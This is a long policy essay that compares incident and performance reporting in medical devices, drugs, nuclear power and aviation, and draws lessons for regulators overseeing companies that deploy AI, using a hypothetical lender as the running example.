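### Six million hidden reports

In the late 1990s, the FDA began to let some device makers send it spreadsheets of injuries and malfunctions instead of individual public reports. It did this because thousands of reports were arriving each month and about 15 people reviewed them. Larry Kessler, the official who proposed this "alternative summary reporting", said in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". With a spreadsheet, reviewers could quickly look for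 new problems or sudden increases.

The FDA intended the exemptions for "well-known and well-characterized events" and mostly excluded deaths from them, according to *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports* (Brennan, 2019). It published the list of exempt devices at first but later withheld it. KFF Health News revealed in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million reports had gone into the hidden database since 2016. In 2016, the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who had seen a stapler lock up during an operation searched the public database and found nothing. Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, said he had never heard of the programme.

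The agency ended the programme in June 2019 and disclosed more than six million reports. MedTech Dive reports that it had granted 108 exemptions. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* describes more than 350,000 apparent breast-implant injuries, many of which were in the hidden reports.

FDA staff could see the stapler figures all along. But the agency began reviewing stapler safety soon after the KFF article appeared, and later tightened its controls, which suggests that public scrutiny made a difference. Secrecy also distorted the market, because a sales representative could show a surgeon only the public reports on a device.

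Regulators can reasonably exempt companies from writing thousands of nearly identical reports, but they should still publish the totals and the list of exemptions. They should also review each exemption regularly, since a well-known problem can become more common. When an exemption ends, they should warn readers about the break in the data. Medtronic's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption ended, and someone unaware of the change might conclude that the staples had become far more dangerous.

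Since August 2018, a separate voluntary programme has let makers of eligible devices report malfunctions in quarterly summaries. Ren and colleagues found that 552 of their 903 AI devices were eligible. Makers had recalled 6.7% of the eligible devices and 1.7% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the gap could be due to chance, but the figures are not evidence that eligible devices need less attention.

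### Setting events against use

Drug makers must send regulators regular reports that compare side effects with how many people took the drug. In the EU, these are called periodic safety update reports. The standard schedule is every six months for a drug's first two years on the market, once a year for the next two, and every three years after that. Each report covers estimated use, new safety concerns, any action the company or a regulator took, and whether the drug's benefits still outweigh its risks.

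Companies rarely know exactly how many people took a drug, so they estimate it from sales. Suppose a company sells 3.65 million daily doses in six months, which is enough to treat 10,000 people for a year (10,000 patient-years). It receives 40 reports of liver injury, or 4 per 1,000 patient-years. In the next six months, sales double and it receives 60 reports. The rate has fallen to 3 per 1,000 patient-years, even though the number of reports has risen by half.

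This rate measures reports rather than injuries. Some patients never take the doses they buy, and doctors do not report most reactions. If doctors lose interest in reporting reactions to a familiar drug, the rate will fall even though the drug is no safer.

Researchers who study devices often lack even an estimate of how often a device is used. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of devices that treat irregular heartbeats, notes that the FDA's MAUDE database does not record how many procedures doctors perform, so its figures cannot show which device is riskier. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* used the maker's yearly sales figures instead. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, as originally adopted, requires makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to write periodic safety reports that include sales and an estimate of the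 population using the device.

Our lender can do better than either industry because it knows exactly how many decisions it made. Suppose three of its faults had occurred in the same year: the data feed that led to 200 wrong refusals, the altered payslips that led to 180 wrong approvals, and the update that led to 900 wrong refusals. Together they changed 1,280 of 160,000 decisions, or 0.8%. The 1,100 wrong refusals were about 1.7% of all refusals. The lender could report these rates each year, along with its repairs and its reasons for continuing to use the model.

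### Finding a weak signal without knowing the use

When regulators do not know how often people use a product, they can compare its reports with those for other products. This is called *disproportionality analysis*. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

PRR = share of the product's reports that mention a problem / share of all other products' reports that mention it

The reports that Babic and colleagues collected can serve as an example, with the glucose meter as the product and injury as the problem:

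| | Injury | Other events | Total | Share with injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose meter | 42 | 233 | 275 | 15.3% |
| All other AI devices | 42 | 626 | 668 | 6.3% |

The ratio is 15.3 / 6.3 = 2.4, with a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 3.6. The meter would meet the criteria analysts often use for a signal worth investigating: a ratio of at least 2, three or more reports, and a statistically clear difference.

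But nearly half of the comparison group is reports on the laboratory machine, few of which include injuries. Excluding that machine leaves 39 injuries in 349 reports (11.2%). Nothing about the meter has changed, but the ratio falls to 1.4, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.1, and the signal disappears.

Even a reliable ratio does not measure risk. If a device deteriorates in every way and reports of every problem double, its ratio stays the same. News coverage of one kind of injury can raise the ratio by prompting more people to report it. The method also cannot detect events that nobody reported. It is most useful for deciding which reports to read first. US law requires the FDA to screen its drug reports and to publish its criteria for posting possible signals, according to the FDA's *New safety information or potential signals*.

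A lending regulator that receives decision counts can calculate real rates, so it will seldom need this method for incident reports. It could still use the method for complaints from the public. If 12% of complaints about lenders that use one document reader mention a wrong income, compared with 4% of complaints about other lenders, the ratio is 3 and an inspector should test the document reader.

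## Event reports and performance indicators in nuclear power and aviation

US nuclear plants send performance figures to their regulator every quarter, and the regulator automatically sends more inspectors if the figures are poor. The rules for crashes and medical devices don't work this way. Aviation depends more on reports of individual events, including confidential reports from people about their own mistakes.

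### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has rated every operating US reactor under its Reactor Oversight Process since 2000. Operators report 17 indicators on matters such as unplanned shutdowns, backup power, leaks and emergency drills, and NRC inspectors check the figures. The NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* gives the thresholds for each indicator. The NRC publishes the results, except those on security, which could help an attacker.

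Each result is rated green, white, yellow or red. Green means that performance is within the normal range and the operator can deal with any problems itself, while the other colours mark increasingly serious departures from that range. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency typically set the limit for green so that about 95% of plants had met it in past data. It based the higher limits on risk where it could. In those cases, yellow means that performance would add at least one case of core damage per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and red means at least one per 10,000 years.

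Inspectors rate the problems they find using the same colours. The NRC combines their findings with the indicators to place each reactor in one of five columns of an "action matrix". The table compares the average for the first ten years, from a review by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists (*The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process*, 2011), with the 2025 results that the NRC (2026) announced in March.

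| Column | What the NRC does | Average number of reactors, 2000–2010 | Reactors in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal inspections | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | Extra inspection to follow up one or two minor problems | 17 | 5 |
| 3 | Further inspections | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | Broader action on deeper or repeated problems | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Shuts the reactor down | 0 | 0 |

### One plant's shutdown rate

A *scram* is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, by its operators or by an automatic system. The NRC calculates the rate of unplanned scrams over the past four quarters:

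Scram rate = unplanned scrams × 7,000 / hours of operation

A reactor that runs 80% of the time operates for about 7,000 hours a year. The result is rated white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25.

The Callaway plant in Missouri had three unplanned scrams in 2020 and ran for fewer hours than usual, NucNet reports. A reactor with three scrams leaves the green band if it runs for fewer than 7,000 hours. If Callaway ran for 6,500 hours, its rate was 3 × 7,000 / 6,500 = 3.2 scrams per 7,000 hours, which is white. If it had run for 8,000 hours, the rate would have been 2.6, which is green. The NRC moved Callaway to the second column and gave it extra oversight.

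Dividing by operating hours makes sense because a reactor that is already off cannot scram. But if a reactor has run for only 2,000 hours, a single scram gives a rate of 3.5 per 7,000 hours, so the NRC marks some results as having insufficient data.

The indicator gives few false alarms, but it often misses a real increase in scrams. For a reactor that runs 8,000 hours a year, it turns white at four scrams. If the reactor averages one scram a year, the indicator will turn white by chance in about 2% of years. If the average doubles to two, it will still be green in about 86% of years.

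### Why nearly every result is green

The GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, reports that only 156 of more than 30,000 indicator results from 2001 to 2005 were outside the green band. That could mean the plants were well run or the indicators were too easy to satisfy.

The critics' best evidence comes from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in March 2002 that corrosion had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC's assessment for the preceding year had put the plant among the best in the country. An NRC task force later found that the agency had given Davis-Besse few inspection hours because it considered the plant a good performer and was dealing with problems at other plants. As UCS points out, fewer inspections led to fewer findings, which seemed to confirm the good rating. A regulator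 that sends inspectors only to lenders with bad figures could make the same mistake, so it should also inspect some of the others at random.

UCS also suspects that the NRC adjusts its findings to suit the number of inspectors available. Each of the NRC's four regions averaged five or six reactors outside the best column, although the regions ranged in size from 21 to 32 reactors. This is weak evidence, since similar plants could produce similar numbers, and the rest of the case is mostly anecdotes from insiders. UCS also describes a success at Palo Verde in Arizona. When results worsened there, the owner blamed isolated events, but extra inspections found more of them, and the owner eventually replaced the plant's senior managers and reversed the decline.

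The NRC replies that it never intended the indicators to cover everything, and that inspections fill the gaps. Before launching the system, it tested the indicators on 17 plants it had already rated. The indicators could generally separate the best plants from the worst, but were less good at distinguishing average ones, a group that included Davis-Besse. After 2002, the agency began to focus more on *safety culture*, meaning whether an organisation gives safety problems the attention they deserve. GAO welcomed the change but considered it slow.

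### When operators manage the indicator

Industry representatives warned the NRC that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor by hand if every manual shutdown, or scram, worsened their figures. The agency tested a replacement indicator for six months, concluded that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. Excluding manual scrams would instead have tempted operators to shut the reactor down by hand just before the automatic system acted. Similarly, if the regulator treated every override of the model as an error, our lender's staff might leave bad decisions alone to protect the figures.

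The indicator for emergency drills is easier to manipulate. To stay green, a plant must perform at least 90% of certain drill tasks correctly over two years. A plant that gets 107 of 120 right, or 89%, can schedule 20 more tasks, get them all right and report 127 of 140, or 91%. The NRC considered limiting the number of drills but decided against it because it wanted plants to practice more. It was more concerned that a plant might coach one small team and use it every time, so it added a second indicator, which requires at least 80% of key emergency staff to take part.

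This works because a drill improves the skill it measures. Our lender could raise its detection rate by planting more attacks that its staff already recognise, but this would give it little protection against new ones. The independent tester should therefore choose the attacks.

Even a well-defined event can lead to disputes. The NRC separately counts scrams with complications, such as a loss of the normal water supply to the steam system. In April 2026, the industry's trade association proposed dropping this indicator. Its *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026) argues that the indicator duplicates the main scram count and accounted for four of the eight requests for clarification submitted since 2022. The main count includes all these events, but it doesn't distinguish a routine shutdown from one that was hard to control.

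### The 2026 cut in inspections

The NRC's staff recently planned to redesign the indicators but dropped the idea, partly because the industry said the agency could already obtain the plant data it needed. The staff instead proposed fewer inspections (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). The commissioners approved the proposal on 25 March 2026. Together with related changes, it reduces routine inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year to roughly 1,250.

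The staff based its case on 25 years of results. Since 2020, US reactors have had about half as many scrams a year as in the system's first five years. Events that could have been the first step towards core damage fell by about 60%. The average number of indicators outside the green band was 86% lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014.

These are large improvements, but they don't show how much the oversight system contributed. King credits plant modifications, better maintenance and additional safety equipment. Operators may have made some of these changes to avoid extra inspections, and others because a reactor that keeps shutting down loses money. The NRC applied the system to the whole country at once, so there is no comparison group.

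Davis-Besse is a reason for caution, because the NRC also reduced inspections there when the plant seemed to be doing well. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the agency can restore inspections if safety declines significantly, and the commissioners ordered a review of the combined effect of all the current reforms. In September, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated that effect.

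A decline in safety will also be harder to spot from the inspection findings. The NRC has changed its test for which minor problems inspectors record and expects fewer findings as a result, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Someone who compares 2027 with 2025 could mistake a drop caused by the new test for an improvement in safety.

The NRC also grades its own work, and an AI regulator could do the same. In 2025, three of the 17 ratings it gave itself were red, including those for completing planned inspections and issuing inspection reports. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) attributes the red ratings mainly to that year's government shutdown.

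### Nuclear event reports

Operators must also report individual events. These were the main deadlines before the current reforms:

| Deadline | Typical events |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| 4 hours | An unplanned scram, or a shutdown that the plant's licence requires |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier, or the loss of a safety function |
| 60 days | A written report on the event, its cause, its significance and the repairs |

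The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September 2026 (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), so operators should check whether these deadlines still apply.

The first notice can be a short phone call, because the NRC staffs an operations centre day and night and can respond at once. The operator then has two months to work out what went wrong. Our lender's short first notice and 60-day report follow the same pattern.

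### INPO and the industry's confidential exchange

The nuclear industry also shares information privately, and greatly expanded this practice after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. The same company had designed the reactor at Three Mile Island, but the operators there had received no clear warning about the problem before they made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

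Later in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO collects reports of events and equipment failures, warns other plants about them, and sends teams of experienced staff to evaluate each plant. It gives its ratings to the plant's executives but doesn't publish them. This confidentiality encourages managers to be frank, but outsiders cannot check whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that pay for it.

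INPO's ratings still have consequences. Chief executives see how their ratings compare with their peers', and the industry's mutual insurer has taken the ratings into account when setting premiums. Operators also have a strong motive to correct a careless competitor, since a serious accident at one plant could lead the government to close others. Lenders have less reason to help each other, because a bank may gain customers when a competitor's model fails. But lenders that use the same model would all benefit from hearing about its faults, so an exchange among each provider's customers seems more promising than one for all lenders.

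### Aviation's three channels

| | Compulsory reports | Confidential reports | Accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | EU Regulation 376/2014 | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) |
| Who starts it | Pilots, controllers, engineers and others whom the law lists | Anyone involved in aviation operations | The board, after an accident |
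| Main purpose | Let authorities follow up significant risks | Learn about mistakes that people might otherwise hide | Find the causes and recommend changes |

Under Regulation 376/2014, staff must report listed occurrences within 72 hours of learning of them, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to inform the authority, which may hear of an event six days after the crew did. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send the authority a preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally finish the analysis within three months. The regulation places a legal duty to report on individual employees, whereas the AI Act places it on the deployer. Under a similar rule for AI, a loan officer who noticed a fault would have to report it even if a manager preferred to wait.

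The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control, so its own actions may have contributed to an accident. Investigators examine the wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records. The airline and manufacturer supply technical experts, but the board decides on the probable cause. Under international standards, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The board can recommend changes but cannot order them.

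### How ASRS handles a report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach procedure, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had shared the lesson only with its own staff. The FAA and NASA, the US space agency, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. NASA runs the system because the agency neither employs nor regulates the people who report.

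The NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the process:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other worker sends in a report, online or by post.
2. Two analysts, themselves experienced aviation staff, read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert an organisation that is able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may phone the person who reported.
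4. They remove all identifying details and return the part of the form with the person's name, which serves as proof of filing.
5. After a final check, they add the studied cases to a public database and destroy the original reports.

The FAA will not fine someone or suspend their licence over a violation if they can prove that they reported it to NASA within ten days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that a violation took place.

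ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, about 408 per working day. By the end of that year, it had received more than two million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Many alerts lead to small fixes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots might miss in bad weather.

### Why ASRS counts are not rates

The number of ASRS reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020. It fell because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet and far fewer people had anything to report, not because flying had become safer.

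Dividing the number of reports by the number of flights would not solve the problem, because people's willingness to report also changes. *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes a sharp rise in reports from US air traffic controllers after they got a new reporting programme that passed copies to ASRS. Protection from penalties also makes people more likely to report events that could get them into trouble. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a stronger reason to file than one who notices a confusing sign. As a result, the database can show how a mistake happens but can't be used to measure how often it happens.

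### Whether these channels made flying safer

According to the FAA, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while airlines and regulators were using safety data to choose improvements. But engines, navigation, cockpit warnings and training also improved. These causes overlap, because reports and investigations often lead to new equipment. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

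The most convincing evidence comes from individual cases in which a report clearly led to a repair, as with the markings in Los Angeles. These cases show that the system finds hazards, but not how many accidents it has prevented.

Reports also don't help if nobody acts on the patterns in them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times from October 2021 to December 2024. The data existed before the crash, but the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

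### What carries over to deployers of AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too much from nuclear technology. Hatz replies that a comparison can also be useful when it explains why a policy would fail elsewhere.

An AI regulator clearly could not match the NRC's amount of inspection. The NRC oversees 95 reactors, which are similar enough to share most indicators. Giving each of 5,000 AI deployers 1,250 hours of inspection a year would take about 3,900 full-time inspectors. The regulator could still decide in advance how it will respond when an indicator gets worse, such as by requiring a written explanation and then inspecting the company. Companies would then know what to expect, and officials would find it harder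 to ignore the problem.

The regulator would also have to consider each deployer's size. A rate per 7,000 hours is a reasonable guide to risk for large reactors because they pose broadly similar dangers, but AI deployers can differ greatly in how many decisions they make. Our lender made four serious errors in 40,000 decisions, while a bank with the same error rate would make 400 in four million. Thresholds should therefore cover both the rate and the number of people harmed.

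Emergency reactor shutdowns and plane crashes are hard to miss, but an applicant who is refused a loan may never learn that the model made a mistake. A lender that copied the nuclear event-reporting rules would report its outages promptly but overlook most of its wrongful refusals, unless it also rechecked random samples of its decisions.

Pilots also have better reasons to report than most office staff. They are trained to recognise danger, they may die in an accident they fail to prevent, and the FAA can take away their licence. A loan officer has no licence to protect and is more likely to fear the employer than the regulator, so a waiver of official penalties would do little to encourage reporting. The separation of roles is easier to copy. A body that neither employs loan officers nor fines lenders could receive their reports, remove the names and warn everyone who uses the same model.

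Few AI faults would justify an investigation as thorough as the NTSB's. The 900 wrong refusals at our lender had a simple cause, which the lender and its supplier found within two weeks. An independent team would be more useful when a fault affects many deployers, or when the provider and the deployers blame each other. The team would need evidence like a flight recorder's, so deployers would have to keep the logs and the exact version of the model until the investigation ended.

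## Checking, protecting and using the reports

Companies can improve their reported figures without entering a false number. A nuclear plant can improve its drill results by scheduling extra drills, and a lender can improve most of its figures just as easily. A regulator therefore needs checks that work even when every entry is technically true. It also has to give companies a reason to be frank and employ enough people to read the reports.

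### Misleading figures without false entries

Our lender finds 120 wrongful refusals in a quarter, or 0.75% of its 16,000 refusals. If it counts only the 45 that it reversed before the quarter ended, the rate falls to 0.28%. Legislators can cause similar undercounting by writing a narrow definition into the law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study by Kesari of US states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification rules. Companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches were 13.1% lower in states that closed this loophole.

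Regulators can fix this by requiring raw counts beside every rate, including the number of cases left out and the reason. They would then see that the lender found 120 errors and excluded 75 because it had not yet reversed them.

A company can also change its test sample. Suppose the lender tests its document reader on 150 scanned payslips and 50 phone photographs. The model reads 147 of the scans and 40 of the photographs correctly, so its error rate is 6.5%. For the next test, staff use 200 scans and no photographs, perhaps because photographs are tedious to label. The error rate falls to about 2%, although the model is no better.

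If the lender keeps its logs, the regulator can draw its own sample and run it through a stored copy of the model. But logs contain personal data, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even after a company has replaced their names with codes. As a compromise, the lender could keep complete records for a random 2% of decisions (3,200 a year for our lender) and for every known incident, and delete the other records on the normal schedule.

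A company can also improve a figure by moving difficult cases to human review. Suppose 500 of the lender's 16,000 refusals are wrong, and 300 of those errors are among 4,000 borderline applicants. The lender sends these applicants to loan officers, who follow the model's advice in all but 30 cases. The lender then reports only the error rate for automated refusals.

| | Refusals | Wrongful refusals | Error rate |
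|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 16,000 | 500 | 3.1% |
| Automated refusals after the change | 12,000 | 200 | 1.7% |
| Loan officers' refusals after the change | 3,970 | 270 | 6.8% |
| All refusals after the change | 15,970 | 470 | 2.9% |

The published rate has almost halved, but applicants are hardly better off. Human review of difficult cases is often sensible, so the regulator should not discourage it. The regulator should require companies to report results for each route separately and for all applicants together.

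A named senior officer should sign each report and list any changes to definitions, test samples or the rules for sending cases to staff. An officer who may have to answer for the figures has a reason to ask how staff produced them, although a signature can't reveal an error.

### Events that nobody looks for

US nursing homes must record residents' serious falls, and the government publishes fall rates to help families choose a home. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2025) compared these records with Medicare hospital claims and found that homes had failed to report 43% of the falls that put residents covered by Medicare in hospital. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report falls, so families who relied on these rates may have chosen homes that merely reported fewer of their falls.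 An earlier comparison, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023), found that 55% of serious falls among home-care patients were unreported.

A lending regulator can use complaints and court judgments instead of hospital claims. Suppose an ombudsman upholds 40 complaints about wrongful refusals, and the lender had already listed 12 of them among its 120 errors before the ombudsman contacted it. The lender had therefore found 30% of the ombudsman's cases. If it finds other errors at the same rate, the total is about 120 / 0.3 = 400, with a plausible range of roughly 260 to 720. The true number is probably towards the upper end of that range or above it, because obvious errors are likely to appear on both lists.

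The regulator should also ask for the lender's own complaint file. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and a public authority only 10% of the time. News reports are a weaker check. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mainly from the media, and notes that media reports usually lack technical detail. Since the database began recording official responses in 2023, only 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

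Automated monitoring leaves gaps too. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers Microsoft's services from June 2020 to February 2024, found that people (engineers as well as customers) reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI services, rather than automated monitors. For Microsoft's other cloud services, the share was 13.7%. Almost half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software, so monitoring may have improved since.

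The study could include only incidents that someone or something had detected, so the 38.3% is not the share of all incidents that monitors missed. Most of the severe incidents were slow responses or failed deployments rather than harm to people. In 14.5% of them, the service kept running but produced bad output or filtered content wrongly. These most resemble a wrongful loan refusal, and Chen and colleagues report that users often discovered this kind of incident. More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents, but 11.0% of the monitors' alarms about generative AI were already false, compared with 3.8% for other services.

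If a lender's reports attribute every incident to an automated alert, it is probably not learning from its complaints.

### Auditors whom the company does not choose

New York's hiring law lets the employer or provider hire the auditor, and an experiment in India suggests why this is risky. In the state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must hire a private firm to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial at 473 plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Independent teams repeated the measurements and found that auditors working under the usual system had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. An audit often cost less than the measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors had probably not taken any measurements.

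The researchers assigned auditors to half the plants, chosen at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the plants, especially the dirtiest, reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, the trial cannot show which mattered most.

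The same design would suit AI audits. The regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on deployers and recheck a fifth of their files. An auditor who passed ten bad files would have about an 89% chance of being caught on at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Rechecking may be easier for AI than for pollution, because a lender that keeps its logs and model can reproduce the original decision exactly.

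### Penalties and protection for companies

Without penalties, a company can profit from failing to report a fault. Suppose that hiding a fault saves our lender €500,000 in compensation, and the regulator discovers one hidden fault in 20. For every 20 faults it hid, the lender would save €9.5 million on the 19 that went undiscovered, so only a fine above €9.5 million for the one discovered would make hiding unprofitable. If audits raised the discovery rate to one in four, a fine above €1.5 million would be enough. Better checks therefore let the regulator deter concealment with smaller fines.

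There is some evidence that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that a duty to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. But heavy penalties may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they can't report what they don't know. Firms that expect a lawsuit sometimes keep fewer records for this reason. A regulator should penalise lenders for skipping required checks as well as for hiding the results, much as the Cruise settlement penalised an omission rather than the crash.

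Supporters of legal protection argue that companies and staff will disclose more if their reports cannot be used against them. In one survey of healthcare workers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, but the survey did not measure whether they actually did so. Confidentiality alone may not be enough. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a reporting programme modelled on aviation's ASRS, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

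Critics object that immunity shields negligence. Our lender installed an update without testing it and wrongly refused 900 people. If a prompt report protected it from every claim, those people could not get compensation for its carelessness. A narrower rule would stop claimants from using the report itself as evidence of fault, but leave them free to sue and to obtain the logs, test results and emails behind it. The lender would still have to tell the 900 what happened, since otherwise they would not know they had a claim. The rule should not protect a company that lied, reported late without good reason or ignored a fault it already knew about. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, written for developers of the most advanced models, likewise combines liability protection with sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

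One reporting system rarely works well both for learning from mistakes and for holding companies responsible. Wei and Heim find that systems usually aim for one or the other, because fines discourage the candour that learning requires. This is another reason to have a separate body collect staff's reports of their own mistakes, as in aviation.

### Protection for staff who speak up

A loan officer may be the only person willing to explain why the lender moved its borderline cases to human review. Existing law might not protect that officer from being fired for it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, points out that many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. A company can take a serious risk or break its own safety policy without breaking the law. The report suggests that legislators consider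 protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of risks, and discusses whether to cover contractors as well.

Employers may fear that wider whistleblower protection will encourage unfounded accusations or leaks of trade secrets. A designated, secure channel to the regulator reduces both risks, because officials can check a claim before anyone publishes it. Contractors should be able to use it too, since an outside analyst who handles a lender's data may know more about the model than any employee. The EU AI Act already builds on the EU's general whistleblower directive and lets people complain to the market surveillance authority.

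### Who may see the reports

Publishing full records gives outsiders the most power to check a lender, as researchers have done with US mortgage data, but it also creates the greatest risks. If each record included the applicant's details, score and outcome, people in a small town might recognise a neighbour, and a competitor or fraudster could work out the cut-off score. Summaries avoid most of these risks but let the lender choose a flattering breakdown. Reports that only the regulator sees can contain everything, but the public must then rely on officials, who may be slow to act, as they were with the FDA's hidden stapler reports.

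Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency often conflicts less with these other interests than companies suggest. Competitors already know much of what a company considers secret, general descriptions of a risk seldom help attackers, and companies can give truly sensitive facts to the government alone. Their argument concerns developers, whose disclosures rarely involve personal data. It is weaker for deployers, because loan and medical records consist almost entirely of personal data.

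A regulator could therefore publish counts and rates for each deployer, let approved researchers analyse records without names in a secure facility, and keep logs and details of unrepaired weaknesses confidential. It should label unaudited figures, because the public may otherwise reward under-reporting, as it did with nursing homes. Factual counts also have a legal advantage in the United States, where Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome.

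### Staff, replies and warnings

Using reports costs much more than collecting them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency may spend billions of dollars over ten years handling compulsory incident reports. A regime for one industry can be much smaller. Suppose 300 lenders each send four periodic reports and five incident reports a year, and officials spend two hours on each periodic report and six on each incident report. That takes 11,400 hours a year, or about seven full-time employees. Auditing 100 of the lenders each year, at 120 hours per audit, would take another seven or eight. Some of these employees must be able to rerun a model and question a statistical test, and people with those skills could earn more at a bank.

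In Gujarat, the regulator considered the old audits unreliable and hardly read them. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, partly because the regulator did not follow them up. To avoid this, the law could require the regulator to answer every incident report within, for example, ten working days and state whether it will investigate, needs more information or has closed the case. Staff would then also know that someone had read their report.

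The most useful response may be to warn others, as with the altered payslips. Bommasani and colleagues support sharing anonymised findings with other companies, and want reports to reach agencies that know the relevant industry. Those agencies can often act under existing law, such as consumer-credit rules.

### Small deployers and overlapping duties

NHTSA estimates that each crash report costs about $250, which suggests that companies can afford to fill in a form. Audits and random rechecks cost far more, and they reveal less at a small lender. A lender that handles 2,000 applications a quarter and makes 10 serious errors per 100,000 decisions will make one serious error every five quarters on average, so its quarterly error rates would be almost meaningless. It could report once a year instead, and the regulator could pool its results with those of similar lenders. It should still report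 serious incidents promptly, because the harm to an applicant does not depend on the lender's size.

Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing thresholds that match the purpose of a rule. US workplace-safety law, for example, partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs. For AI, the number of people affected and the seriousness of the decision are better measures than the number of employees, because a firm of eight people could screen 200,000 job applicants a year.

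They also suggest that developers could be exempt from some reporting if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. Such an exemption would work badly for deployers, because tests before launch could easily have missed the lender's faults, which came from a data feed, a renamed field and doctored payslips.

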